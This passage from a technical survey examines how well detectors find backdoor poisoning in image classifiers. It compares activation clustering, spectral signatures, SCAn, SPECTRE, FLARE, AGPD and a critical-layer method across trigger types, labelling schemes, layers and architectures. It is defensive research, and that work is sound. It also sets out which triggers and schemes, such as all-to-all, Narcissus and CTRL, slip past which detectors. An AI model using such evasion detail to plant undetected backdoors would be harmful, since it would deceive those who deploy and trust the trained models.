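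WaNet, ISSBA and BppAttack, which make small changes across the image, reached the summary token in earlier layers than fixed patterns did. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that a network can detect such changes in each piece of the image separately, whereas a fixed pattern looks different in each piece, so detecting it depends on position. The Blend attack covers the whole image, but they group it with patch triggers because its picture is always the same. The area a trigger covers is therefore a poor guide to its group, which depends on how the network can recognise the trigger.

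They also built a detector that examines only the early layers' weights. It easily found WaNet and BppAttack, was borderline on ISSBA and did not work on patches. They ran no clustering detector, and r alone can't predict how one would perform. r is the distance between an image with the trigger and the same image without it, but D in the model above is the distance between poisoned images and clean images of the target class. A prediction would also need the spread of each group.

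### Position

Xiang and colleagues found that their backdoor still worked when they moved the trigger pixel slightly from its training position at test time. This is probably because convolutional networks apply the same filters across the whole image, which also suggests that small movements change the features little.

Moving the trigger further has more effect on the attack. Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, compared a black square in a fixed place with one placed at random, but did not test a detector. On photographs of flowers, the two squares were the most effective of the four triggers they tried. On CIFAR-10, the fixed square was still among the top two, but the random one was not.

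Guo and colleagues poisoned a face recognition dataset with three 30 × 30 patches, each with its own pattern, position and target class. The test therefore does not isolate the effect of position, and no class contained triggers in more than one position. CCA-UD found 99.7 per cent of the poisoned images and Beatrix 99.8 per cent. SCAn found 66.7 per cent, with an AUROC of 0.833, which is what it would score if it detected the poison in two of the target classes and missed it in the third.

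A moving trigger could be harder to detect than a fixed one, as SPECTRE's failure with three different trigger pixels in one class suggests. If the movement splits the poisoned samples into several small groups, a method that looks for one group may miss them. But if the network learns one response to the trigger wherever it appears, the poisoned samples should stay together. None of these studies tests either possibility directly.

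### Physical objects

Objects in photographs vary in apparent size, angle and lighting without any digital editing. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers with and without seven objects, including sunglasses, a bandana, stickers and earrings. They fine-tuned the last two layers of existing face recognition networks on these photographs. All the objects except the earrings made reliable triggers.

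The earrings were a less effective trigger because they were not on the face. When Wenger and colleagues digitally moved them onto the face, the attack success rate rose from 69 to 99 per cent. Moving the sunglasses off the face lowered their success rate from 99 to 81 per cent. Size was probably not the cause, because two temporary tattoos about the same size as the earrings worked well.

They then tested detectors on the six successful objects. Activation clustering detected between 41 and 54 per cent of the poisoned images, with false-positive rates between 58 and 74 per cent. Spectral signatures detected between 41 and 45 per cent, and retraining afterwards lowered the attack success rate by less than two percentage points. Poisoned images with larger objects were no easier to detect than those with small ones. Activation clustering detected 47 per cent of those with sunglasses, 42 per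 cent of those with the bandana and 43 per cent of those with dot stickers. Its results varied widely between target classes.

Wenger and colleagues attribute the failures to the objects themselves, which a network trained on faces may already represent in its features. The activations of clean and poisoned images were indeed correlated, with coefficients between 0.33 and 0.86. But the amount of poison could also explain the failures. The training set had about 428 clean photographs, roughly 43 per person, and poison made up 25 per cent of the total. That is about 143 poisoned photographs, all labelled as the same person, so around 77 per cent of the target class was poisoned. Both detectors rely on poison being the minority, so high false-positive rates are to be expected.

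The experiment doesn't show that physical triggers are harder to detect than digital ones, because it didn't test a digital patch with the same number of images.

*Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) uses a physical trigger, the distortion from an overdriven amplifier, to fool a network that identifies how a radio signal encodes its data. The paper reports that the resulting activations closely resemble those of clean signals, because ordinary equipment causes similar distortion. K-means therefore has little basis for separating the two groups, even though the trigger affects the whole signal.

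### Sweeps of size, and a missing experiment

*Hidden Backdoor Attack against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Modulation Classifiers* (Huang, Liu and Wang, 2023) also used radio signals, and tested activation clustering at different trigger sizes. The trigger was a random pattern of varying length, added at a random position in signals of 128 time steps. At every length, 100 of the 250 signals in the target class were poisoned. Detection became more reliable as the pattern grew longer.

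But the attack also became more successful with longer patterns, so they may have been easier to find only because the network had learned them better. The attack differs from an ordinary patch attack because Huang and colleagues altered genuine target-class signals until their features resembled those of source-class signals carrying the pattern. They therefore partly chose where the poisoned samples lay in feature space.

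Studies of attacks confirm that success depends on careful control of the trigger. *TrojanZoo* (2020) found that success depended strongly on the trigger's transparency and little on its size, except that partly transparent single-pixel triggers failed on ImageNet. An intermediate size can also work best. In *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026), which attacks models that group images without labels, a 50 × 50 patch was more effective than a 40 × 40 or 60 × 60 one.

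Other kinds of detector have been tested more systematically across trigger sizes and opacities. *Universal Backdoor Attacks Detection via Adaptive Adversarial Probe* (2022) tested a detector that examines finished models. It used square triggers from 2 × 2 to 14 × 14 on CIFAR-10 and several levels of transparency, and trained 24 backdoored models for each setting. *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) also varied size and transparency, and its detection rate stayed above 96 per cent when the trigger was 50 or 80 per cent transparent. Neither method clusters training samples by their features, so the results don't carry over to clustering-based detection.

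None of these studies tests a feature-clustering detector while varying trigger size, opacity and position separately and holding attack success constant. Such an experiment could use the same range of square sizes, several values of the opacity λ, and triggers that stay in one place or move between images. It would need several training runs per setting, and clean models to measure false alarms.

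Holding attack success constant is the hardest part. Fixing the number of poisoned images at a level where nearly every trigger works, and comparing only settings with similar success rates, would be better than adding more poison for the weaker triggers, which would raise the contaminated fraction and so affect the detectors directly. Repeating the comparison at several contaminated fractions would show whether the result depends on the amount of poison.

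The experimenter should also measure D and s in the features. If size, opacity and position affect detection only by changing the separation D/s, triggers with the same D/s should be about equally easy to detect at a given contaminated fraction. Large differences in detectability between such triggers would mean that something else matters too, such as whether the poisoned samples form one cluster or several.

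## Changed labelling schemes and the choice of layer

Most of the attacks discussed so far were all-to-one and relabelled their poisoned images, so one class contained a group of images that belonged in other classes. Activation clustering is designed to detect this pattern. Other labelling schemes change how many classes contain poison, how much poison each class contains, or whether the poisoned images differ in content from the clean images in the same class.

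### The same poison under five schemes

The table shows where 5,000 poisoned images end up in CIFAR-10, at a poisoning rate of 10 per cent.

| Labelling scheme | Classes with poison | Poisoned images in each | Clean images in each | Contaminated fraction | True classes of the poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% | The other nine |
| Source-specific | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% | The chosen source classes |
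| All-to-all | 10 | 500 | 4,500 | 10% | The previous class |
| Untargeted | 10 | About 500 | About 4,500 | About 10% | Many different classes |
| Clean-label | 1 | 5,000 | 0 | 100% | The target class itself |

In a clean-label attack, the content of each poisoned image matches its label. A network learns little about a trigger added to such images, because it can classify them by their content. The label-consistent attack, a common clean-label method, therefore distorts each image to make its content harder to recognise and then adds the trigger.

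In a source-specific attack, the correctly labelled cover images make the network rely on an image's content as well as the trigger, so the features of poisoned images may be more similar to those of clean images.

All-to-all attacks have a similar effect. The network must label a patched 3 as a 4 and a patched 7 as an 8, so it can't assign a label from the trigger alone. Hou and colleagues found that attack success approached 100 per cent within ten epochs for all-to-one attacks, but stayed below clean-image accuracy for all-to-all attacks and near zero for untargeted ones.

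All-to-all and untargeted attacks also leave no clean class for comparison. A detector that looks for an outlier class cannot find one if every class contains the same amount of poison.

### Clean-label attacks

Activation clustering detected none of the label-consistent poison in Hou and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10, but this result is weak evidence about clean-label attacks in general. They set the poisoning rate to 10 per cent for every attack, which in a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 means altering all 5,000 images of the target class. The class then has no clean images for activation clustering to separate from the poisoned ones.

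They don't discuss this reading, but their accuracy figures support it. A network trained on clean data was 94.2 per cent accurate, and the one with the label-consistent backdoor was 84.2 per cent. One would expect a ten-point loss if the network no longer recognised ordinary images of one class in ten. Activation clustering flagged 7.4 per cent of the clean images, almost the same as the 7.3 per cent it flagged in a dataset with no poison.

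Qi and colleagues provide a better test because they altered only 150 images, 3 per cent of the target class. The table includes their source-specific attack, which used 150 poisoned images and 150 cover images. The detector columns give the share of poisoned images removed, averaged over three runs.

| Attack | Attack success rate | Silhouette score | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SCAn | SPECTRE |
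|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label | 93.6% | 0.40 | 33.3% | 94.4% | 66.7% | 100.0% |
| Source-specific | 96.5% | 0.29 | 33.1% | 62.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The averages near a third and two thirds probably mean that a detector found all the poison in one or two of the three runs and none in the rest. The attack success rates after retraining fit this explanation. If activation clustering had removed the clean-label backdoor in one run and left it untouched in two, the average success rate would be two thirds of 93.6 per cent, or 62.4 per cent, against a reported 62.2 per cent. For the source-specific attack, the same calculation gives 64.3 per cent, against a reported 65.2 per cent.

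Activation clustering was therefore unreliable on these attacks, and a defender who trains only once could get either outcome. SPECTRE's results show that the features did separate the poison. When Qi and colleagues doubled the number of clean-label images to 300, all four detectors removed all of them, and activation clustering discarded only 0.1 per cent of the clean images.

Qi and colleagues also dispute part of the original account of the source-specific attack. Tang and colleagues designed the attack to make poisoned and clean features overlap, but Qi and colleagues found a clear gap between the two when they trained the network with random flips and crops. The defender's training method can therefore affect whether this attack is detectable.

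Clean-label attacks vary greatly. *RPP* (2026) reports the following results for three of them, with an ordinary patch attack for comparison. SIG adds a wave pattern to the image. Sleeper Agent and Narcissus use optimisation to compute small changes.

| Attack | Activation clustering, true-positive rate | Activation clustering, false-positive rate | Spectral signatures, true-positive rate | Spectral signatures, false-positive rate |
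|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (labels changed) | 97.8% | 2.8% | 93.1% | 5.6% |
| SIG | 78.9% | 10.4% | 61.0% | 20.1% |
| Sleeper Agent | 45.6% | 17.9% | 61.3% | 5.1% |
| Narcissus | 9.3% | 26.7% | 12.1% | 8.5% |

Activation clustering did worse than random selection on Narcissus, flagging a larger share of the clean images than of the poisoned ones. The Narcissus trigger is designed to strengthen the evidence for the target class, which may explain why the poisoned images don't form a separate group. But ASSET, a detector that compares losses, detected 92.1 per cent of the poisoned images in the same tests, with a false-positive rate of 4.3 per cent.

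### All-to-all and untargeted attacks

Hou and colleagues tested seven kinds of trigger under both of these schemes on CIFAR-10. Activation clustering caught at most 0.04 per cent of the poison in the all-to-all attacks and at most 0.66 per cent in the untargeted ones. Four detectors that don't use feature clustering also did poorly, catching at most 35 per cent of the poison in any attack.

Hou and colleagues attribute such failures to poor separation in the last hidden layer, but their false-positive rates suggest that activation clustering failed for a different reason. In each of the seven all-to-all attacks, it flagged about 10 per cent of the clean images. That is about 4,500 images, the number of clean images in one class. After the defender removed the flagged images and retrained the network, accuracy fell by 9 to 10 percentage points, as it would if the network had lost a class.

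The detector therefore seems to have flagged nearly all the clean images in one class and almost none of the 500 poisoned ones. If so, the clustering separated clean from poisoned images in that class almost perfectly, but the decision rule labelled the wrong cluster as poisoned. The results for Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, show the same pattern. Under all-to-all attacks, the detector flagged between 0.46 and 0.50 per cent of the clean images, which is about the share that belongs to a single class.

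Choosing the other cluster would not have been enough, because a rule that flags only one class can catch at most about a tenth of the poison in an all-to-all attack on CIFAR-10, however good its clusters are.

Yuan and colleagues obtained very different results for activation clustering at the same poisoning rate and on a similar network. It detected 28.8 per cent of the poisoned samples in an all-to-all BadNets attack and 50.0 per cent in an all-to-all attack with the ISSBA trigger. On another network, VGG19-BN, it detected 79.5 and 99.4 per cent respectively. It detected none in the all-to-one versions of these attacks on the first network.

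This version of activation clustering thus detected all-to-all attacks more easily, while Hou and colleagues' version did better on all-to-one attacks. The amount of poisoned data in each class may explain the difference. The size limit probably blocked the clusters in the all-to-one attacks, but it would not block a cluster that holds only a tenth of its class.

Yuan and colleagues also tested attacks on five target classes, each poisoned with samples from one source class. About 17 per cent of each target class was poison.

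| Trigger | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SCAn | AGPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.5% | 5.4% | 0.0% | 98.5% |
| Blend | 79.7% | 14.9% | 0.0% | 98.5% |
| Low-frequency pattern | 99.7% | 33.8% | 0.0% | 99.2% |
| ISSBA | 99.4% | 32.4% | 0.0% | 98.9% |
| A different trigger for each target class | 58.1% | 14.6% | 0.0% | 92.0% |

These are true-positive rates, and AGPD is Yuan and colleagues' own method. Activation clustering's rates of 79.7 and 58.1 per cent are close to four fifths and three fifths, so it may have found the poison in four of the five target classes in the first case and three in the second. Its false-positive rate never exceeded 0.7 per cent. K-means itself can evidently handle poison in several classes when each class contains one moderately sized foreign group.

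SCAn found no poison in these attacks or in the two all-to-all attacks, although it caught over 96 per cent of the poison in the all-to-one BadNets and ISSBA attacks. Its comparison with the median class fails when half or all of the classes contain poison. Spectral signatures flagged about 15 per cent of all images, so a detection rate of 14.9 per cent is no better than chance.

### Where the separation appears

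Even with a sound decision rule, a detector that inspects only the last hidden layer can miss a difference that exists earlier in the network.

Hou and colleagues looked for such differences by plotting the features of 2,000 training images at several layers with t-SNE. In the all-to-all BadNets attack, the poisoned images were separate in shallow and middle layers, such as layers 6 and 10, but less so in deeper ones. The untargeted BadNets attack also showed a gap in those earlier layers. In the all-to-all WaNet attack, most layers showed no clear separation.

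These plots combine images from all ten classes, whereas activation clustering examines one class at a time. The last layers group images by the label the network assigns, so poisoned images from an all-to-all attack are spread among ten groups. They can still form a distinct subgroup within each one, as the false-positive rates above suggest. The plots therefore show that the poisoned images no longer form a single group in deep layers, but they don't show that poisoned and clean images overlap within every class.

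Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, measured separation within the target class. At each layer, they averaged the features of trusted images from that class. They then compared this average with other images' features using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction.

In the second half of the network, clean images of the target class moved towards the class average first. Poisoned images stayed further away until a later layer, where the trigger took effect and moved them towards the average too. The gap was widest between these two stages, at what Jebreel and colleagues call the critical layer. In a BadNets attack on a traffic sign classifier, the poisoned and clean images had become similar by the last feature layer.

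All the attacks in their study had a single target class. Like Hou and colleagues, they found that the last hidden layer is not always the best choice, but the two studies suggest different layers. The best layer for an all-to-all attack may be in the first half of the network, which the critical-layer method does not search.

### FLARE, step by step

FLARE does not rely on one layer chosen in advance. It also clusters the whole training set at once, without using labels. All the poisoned images share the trigger, so they may form one group even when an attack spreads them across ten classes.

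The first stage turns each image into a list of unusual activations:

1. Train a network on the suspect data and pass every training image through it. Each convolutional layer produces many channels, and each channel is a grid of activations that records where in the image a pattern occurs.
2. Put the activations on a common scale. A batch-normalisation layer stores the mean μ and variance σ² of each channel, and FLARE uses them to convert an activation a into exp(−(a − μ)²/(2σ²)) / √(2πσ²). This is the height of a bell curve at a, so activations far from the mean in either direction receive low values. The paper's printed formula omits the square on (a − μ), but the explanation that follows it requires one.
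3. Keep the lowest value in each channel, which marks its most unusual activation.
4. Join the values from all the layers into one vector. For ResNet-18 this contains several thousand numbers.

The second stage looks for a compact group among these vectors:

5. Reduce the vectors to a few dimensions with UMAP.
6. Cluster them with HDBSCAN, which builds a tree of clusters. It starts with a low density threshold, where nearly all the points belong together, and raises it. Sparse regions drop out and clusters split into smaller ones.
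7. Check whether the larger branch of the tree is stable. Stability is λₑ − λₛ, where λₛ is the density at which a cluster appears and λₑ is the density at which it splits. If the stability of this branch does not exceed a threshold ξ within the first few levels, remove the network's last layer from the vectors and repeat steps 5 to 7.
8. Once the larger branch is stable, split the tree at its root into two clusters and flag the more stable one as poisoned.

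Step 7 removes late layers because they separate the classes from one another. If FLARE included them, clean images could form ten compact groups, and FLARE might wrongly flag one as poison. Without them, clean images of all classes should form one broad group. In Hou and colleagues' test, skipping this step raised the false-positive rate from 0 to 20.2 per cent.

Step 8 assumes that images with the same trigger stay together at higher densities than ordinary images do. This step has no size limit, so FLARE can find poison in a class that contains only poisoned images. But FLARE can also flag a very large part of a clean dataset if the clean images form the more stable cluster.

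### FLARE's results and thresholds

The table gives the range of Hou and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and a poisoning rate of 10 per cent.

| Labelling scheme | Attacks | Activation clustering, true-positive rate | FLARE, true-positive rate | FLARE, highest false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-one, labels changed | 7 | 0% to 99.9% | 98.1% to 100% | 0.02% |
| Clean-label | 1 | 0% | 100% | 0.00% |
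| All-to-all | 7 | 0% to 0.04% | 95.8% to 100% | 0.27% |
| Untargeted | 7 | 0% to 0.66% | 80.5% to 100% | 0.10% |

WaNet had the lowest detection rate under each of the three schemes that changed labels. For the untargeted attacks, FLARE caught 80.5 per cent of the poisoned images for WaNet and at least 97.9 per cent for every other trigger. On a dataset with no poison, FLARE flagged 0.01 per cent of the images.

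FLARE's 100 per cent on the clean-label attack needs the same caution as activation clustering's zero. The attack probably altered the whole target class, so FLARE would have removed every example of that class. The retrained network never produced the target label for triggered images, and its accuracy was only 84.6 per cent, which fits a network with nine classes left. But Hou and colleagues also tested this attack and four others at poisoning rates from 2 to 10 per cent, and true-positive rates stayed close to 100 per cent. At 2 per cent, the attack alters only a fifth of the class, so FLARE can evidently separate the poisoned images from clean ones with the same label.

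The attack success rate after retraining can be misleading for untargeted attacks, because a distortion that confuses any network produces a high rate without a backdoor. With the Blend trigger, the success rate was still 63.6 per cent after FLARE, but a network trained on clean data misclassified 69.6 per cent of the triggered images. For the all-to-all attacks, the success rate fell from between 56 and 93 per cent to below 8 per cent.

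When Hou and colleagues kept only one value from each layer, instead of one from each channel, the true-positive rate fell to about 90 per cent on the all-to-all and untargeted BadNets attacks and to 88.3 per cent on all-to-one ISSBA.

The results also depend on the stability threshold ξ. Hou and colleagues varied it from 0.01 to 0.05 on five attacks, and the true-positive rate was at least 99.98 per cent throughout. False positives were a different matter:

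| ξ | Label-consistent | All-to-all BadNets | All-to-one BadNets, all-to-one ISSBA and untargeted BadNets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.03 | At most 0.01% | 0.00% | At most 0.01% |
| 0.04 | 33.9% | 0.00% | At most 0.01% |
| 0.05 | 33.9% | 40.7% | At most 0.01% |

Doubling the default of 0.02 was enough to make FLARE discard a third of the clean images in one attack. Flagging a third of the dataset would at least be an obvious warning sign. Changing the number of tree levels that FLARE checks from one to five made little difference.

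Other groups have had less success with FLARE. Yang and colleagues, for example, found near-zero detection rates on several all-to-one attacks. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) tested FLARE on four clean-label backdoors: Narcissus and three variants of an attack called Wicked Oddities. FLARE gave the lowest attack success rate of any defence on three of them, but it discarded so much data that the retrained networks were only 46 to 55 per cent accurate.

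*Beyond Small Patches* (2026) found a similar problem with all-to-one attacks on ImageNet-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. FLARE reduced the success of an attack with a physical trigger to 6.4 per cent, but accuracy on clean images averaged 55.2 per cent across the all-to-one attacks. The paper's own defence kept it at 78.1 per cent, close to the accuracy of an undefended network. Both studies measured the retrained network, so they do not show whether FLARE chose the wrong cluster or one with too many clean images.

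### The critical-layer method

Jebreel and colleagues compare each input with trusted images and don't cluster anything. Their method screens the inputs that a finished model receives, and works as follows:

1. For each class, average the features of the trusted images at every layer in the second half of the network.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between each trusted image and its class average at each layer.
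3. Find the layer where the average similarity rises most from the layer before. The critical layer is usually this one or one of the two before it.
4. Add up each trusted image's similarities at these three layers, and calculate the mean and standard deviation of the sums.
5. When the model assigns a new input to the class, compute the same sum. Flag the input if its sum is more than 2.5 standard deviations below the mean.

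If the sums followed a bell curve, about 0.6 per cent of clean inputs would fall below this limit. In practice the false-positive rate was between 1.2 and 1.6 per cent on CIFAR-10, and between 4.7 and 6.7 per cent on the GTSRB traffic signs. The true-positive rate was at least 91.0 per cent in all twelve tests.

The method judges each input separately, so the size of the poisoned group doesn't directly affect the decision. Jebreel and colleagues used a tenth of the test set as trusted images, which is about 100 per class on CIFAR-10. Their label-consistent attack had a poisoning rate of 5 per cent, which meant altering half the target class. The method detected every triggered input.

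Activation clustering also detected all of the triggered inputs in that test, but with a false-positive rate of 31.2 per cent. SCAn detected only 0.02 per cent of them. On GTSRB with another network, activation clustering detected 4.8 per cent of triggered inputs and SCAn 30.5 per cent, while the critical-layer method again detected all of them.

*Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis (Extended Abstract)*, a 2024 summary, adds that the poisoning rate had little effect on the detector and that existing detectors can also benefit from its choice of layer. The second finding supports the view that some failures of older methods come from analysing the wrong layer. The work includes no tests of all-to-all or untargeted attacks. The procedure could in principle run on every class, since it never compares one class with another.

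### AGPD: directions instead of positions

Yuan and colleagues use gradients rather than activations. For each training image and each layer, they calculate how a small increase in each channel's activations would change the network's score for the image's label. These values form a vector called the activation gradient. Even when poisoned and clean images of the target class have similar features near the end of the network, their gradients can point in different directions.

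The method, AGPD, starts with one trusted image per class as a reference. Let θ₀ be the angle between a sample's gradient and the reference's, and θ* the angle between the sample's gradient and that of the sample furthest from the reference. AGPD then proceeds in three stages:

1. For each class and layer, measure how widely the gradients spread by ρ, the square root of the average of (cos θ₀ − cos θ*)². A class in which all the gradients point the same way has a ρ of 0.
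2. Compare each class's ρ with the median, in units of the typical deviation from it, and use the layer where some class stands out most. Flag classes that exceed e², the same cut-off as in SCAn.
3. Within a flagged class, score each sample by s = (1 − cos θ*) / ((1 − cos θ*) + (1 − cos θ₀)), which is near 0 for samples far from the reference. Remove those below 0.05, recalculate, and repeat until no samples remain. Then go back to the round at which the distribution of scores had settled, and treat only the samples removed before it as poisoned.

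The second stage has SCAn's weakness, because no class stands out in an all-to-all attack. Yuan and colleagues therefore add a fallback to AGPD that flags every class whose ρ is above 0.3 if the comparison flags none. This worked on their all-to-all attacks, but a fixed threshold may not suit other data. A clean dataset should also trigger the fallback. Their detection tables include none, so they don't show how often it raises false alarms.

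Gradients separated the groups better than activations did. For the BadNets, Blend, low-frequency and ISSBA triggers, the best silhouette score across layers ranged from 0.61 to 0.70 for gradients and from 0.47 to 0.53 for activations. The separation was usually strongest in the later intermediate layers.

The main tests used ten trusted images per class. With only one per class, AGPD still detected over 90 per cent of the poisoned samples in many attacks, and using more mainly reduced false positives. AGPD also kept a high true-positive rate when the trusted images came from a different dataset with the same ten classes.

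### The three methods on the same attacks

All figures below are for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 or a close variant. Each cell gives the true-positive rate followed by the false-positive rate. The FLARE and AGPD tests used a poisoning rate of 10 per cent, except for AGPD's clean-label tests, which used 5 per cent. The critical-layer tests used 5 per cent, except for those on WaNet and the input-aware attack, which used 10 per cent.

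| | FLARE | Critical-layer method | AGPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it screens | Training images | Inputs to a finished model | Training images |
| Trusted images per class | None | About 100 | 10 |
| BadNets, all-to-one | 100% / 0.00% | 99.4% / 1.4% | 90.1% / 0.03% |
| WaNet, all-to-one | 98.1% / 0.00% | 91.0% / 1.5% | 97.8% / 0.3% |
| Input-aware, all-to-one | 100% / 0.00% | 99.1% / 1.3% | 88.3% / 1.1% |
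| Label-consistent | 100% / 0.00% | 100% / 1.2% | Not tested |
| SIG (clean-label) | Not tested | Not tested | 100% / 0.04% |
| Source-specific | Not tested | Not tested | 100% / 0.07% |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 100% / 0.00% | Not tested | 97.3% / 0.02% |
| ISSBA, all-to-all | 99.7% / 0.3% | Not tested | 98.1% / 0.02% |
| BadNets, untargeted | 100% / 0.00% | Not tested | Not tested |

AGPD also detected 99.8 per cent of the poisoned samples in CTRL, a clean-label attack on which activation clustering, SCAn and Beatrix detected none. Yuan and colleagues found little separation between poisoned and clean activations in the last convolutional layer for this attack, so CTRL is a better example of failed separation than the all-to-all results.

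The results in each column come from the group that designed the method. FLARE covers the most labelling schemes and needs no trusted data, but it is also the only one of the three with the poor outside results described above. The other two depend on trusted images, which clean-label attacks make harder to obtain. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86 per cent of poisoned images whose labels were correct. In the same study, five defences that rely on trusted images failed when less than 1 per cent of those images were poisoned. AGPD could be especially vulnerable, because a poisoned reference image would make the clean images in its class look distant.

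## Other image-model architectures and larger datasets

Most of the detection results so far come from ResNets trained on small images in ten classes. A different network changes the features a detector receives. A larger dataset changes both the images and the number of clean images in each class, and that number can matter more.

### What a detector takes from the network

The number of features in the last hidden layer varies widely between networks. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, it was 64 in ResNet-20, 512 in VGG-16 (an older convolutional network without shortcut connections) and 1,280 in MobileNet-V2 (a compact network designed for phones). SCAn estimates covariance matrices, each with d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries for d features, which is 2,080 entries for ResNet-20 and 819,840 for MobileNet-V2. SCAn did not finish on MobileNet-V2 within two hours, so Qi and colleagues used PCA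 to reduce the features to 128 dimensions before running it. PCA can remove the direction that separates poisoned images from clean ones if the features vary little along it.

Pooling determines how much a local trigger affects the features. The last convolutional layer of a ResNet produces a grid of activations for each channel, and the network averages each grid into one number. If a small patch raises one of 16 grid positions by 8, the average rises by 0.5. The original VGG networks pass the whole grid to fully connected layers, which can give each position its own weight. FLARE avoids this averaging by keeping the most unusual activation in each channel.

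FLARE also needs batch normalisation, because it uses each channel's stored mean and variance to put activations on a common scale. Standard vision transformers use layer normalisation, which calculates a new mean and variance from each token's activations and stores neither. A defender could measure the missing statistics by passing the training set through the network once more, but would also need a substitute for FLARE's channel grids, such as the values of one feature across all the tokens. Hou and colleagues did not test FLARE with these changes.

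A vision transformer also has more than one possible "last hidden layer". ViT-B/16, a common model, cuts a 224 × 224 picture into 196 squares and represents each by a token of 768 numbers. Some vision transformers classify the picture from an extra summary token, while others average the tokens for all the squares. Averaging divides a change confined to one token by 196, but the summary token can draw heavily on the square that contains the trigger. The same poisoned images could therefore be easy to separate in one representation and hard in the other.

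### Other convolutional networks

Hou and colleagues ran FLARE on VGG-19 and MobileNetV2 with five CIFAR-10 attacks: all-to-one BadNets and ISSBA, the label-consistent attack, and the all-to-all and untargeted versions of BadNets. The true-positive rate was at least 99.9 per cent in all ten tests. The false-positive rate was zero in nine of them and 9.86 per cent for untargeted BadNets on VGG-19.

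That false-positive rate is about 4,440 clean images, close to the roughly 4,500 clean images in a single class, so FLARE may have put one whole class in the poisoned cluster. It drops late layers to avoid this error, and its stopping rule may have kept too many late layers on VGG-19. These tests show that FLARE can work beyond ResNets, but all the networks were convolutional and had the batch-normalisation layers that it requires.

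Qi and colleagues tested VGG-16 and MobileNet-V2 only with two attacks they had designed to reduce latent separation. Activation clustering, SCAn and SPECTRE removed no poison on either network. Spectral signatures removed 59.3 and 53.3 per cent of the poison on VGG-16, 13.3 and 10.0 per cent on ResNet-20, and only 3.3 and 2.7 per cent on MobileNet-V2. The network affected the result, but without results for ordinary attacks on all three networks, it is unclear whether VGG-16 makes poison easier to find in general.

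### More classes and larger pictures

Hou and colleagues also tested activation clustering on Tiny ImageNet, using the same ResNet-18 architecture and 10 per cent poisoning rate as on CIFAR-10. The table gives true-positive rates for all-to-one attacks.

| Trigger | Activation clustering, CIFAR-10 | Activation clustering, Tiny ImageNet | FLARE, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
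| Trojan | 99.6% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| WaNet | 90.4% | 62.2% | 93.7% |
| Blend | 0.0% | 46.5% | 100.0% |

The number of classes offers a simpler explanation than more complex pictures for the fall from 99.5 per cent to zero on BadNets. Each of Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes holds 0.5 per cent of the images, so at a poisoning rate of 10 per cent, about 95 per cent of the target class is poisoned (0.10/0.105), compared with 50 per cent on CIFAR-10. Poisoned images outnumber clean ones in that class by 20 to 1, so a method that looks for a poisoned minority is unlikely to work.

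The results for Blend and WaNet fit this explanation. Activation clustering flagged about half of the poisoned images and almost no clean ones, as it would if k-means had split a class made up almost entirely of poisoned images into two groups. FLARE clusters the whole dataset at once, so the composition of one class affects it less. On unpoisoned data, however, it wrongly flagged 2.9 per cent of Tiny ImageNet, compared with 0.01 per cent of CIFAR-10.

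Qi and colleagues kept the amount of poison much lower when they changed datasets. They trained ResNet-20 on the 43-class GTSRB dataset and on Imagenette, which has ten classes of larger photographs. The table shows the share of poisoned images each detector removed, with the CIFAR-10 results for comparison.

| Dataset and trigger | Poisoning rate | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SCAn | SPECTRE |
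|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 0.3% | 100.0% | 98.0% | 99.1% | 100.0% |
| GTSRB, patch | 0.5% | 97.7% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| Imagenette, patch | 1.0% | 0.0% | 70.2% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Blend | 0.3% | 0.0% | 53.8% | 0.0% | 96.4% |
| GTSRB, Blend | 0.3% | 84.8% | 70.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Imagenette, Blend | 0.3% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

On Imagenette, the patch attack filled only about 9 per cent of the target class, so an excess of poison can't explain why activation clustering and SCAn found nothing. SPECTRE removed all the poison, so the features did separate it. However, the triggers also changed, because Qi and colleagues needed a stronger patch for the larger photographs and replaced the blended cartoon with random noise.

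On GTSRB, SPECTRE removed none of the Blend poison. It also removed none of the poison in the Dynamic and source-specific attacks, although it had caught almost all of that poison on CIFAR-10. SPECTRE may have picked the wrong class, since GTSRB has more classes and their sizes differ greatly.

Spectral signatures has a different weakness on datasets with many classes. It removes 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned images from every class. If that assumption is correct, the poisoning rate is p and there are K equal classes, the method removes

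1.5 × p × K

of the whole dataset. At 0.3 per cent poison, this comes to 4.5 per cent of CIFAR-10 and about 19 per cent of a 43-class dataset. Qi and colleagues lost 17.8 per cent of the clean images on GTSRB, whose classes are unequal. With 200 classes the formula gives 90 per cent, and with 1,000 classes it exceeds the size of the dataset. A defender has to remove fewer images from each class, at the risk of leaving more poison behind. *PiDAn* (2022) reports that spectral signatures removed less than half of the poison on ImageNet and less than 30 per cent on GTSRB.

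### The survey by Abad and colleagues

Abad and colleagues took their 183 papers mainly from nine leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025. ResNets were the most common networks and CIFAR-10 the most common dataset. Most papers tested a defence on three datasets and one to three kinds of model. Only about 5 per cent reported how long the defence took to run, and most did not discuss its effect on a clean model. The survey gives good reason to doubt that published results carry over to other networks, but it doesn't show how often they don't.

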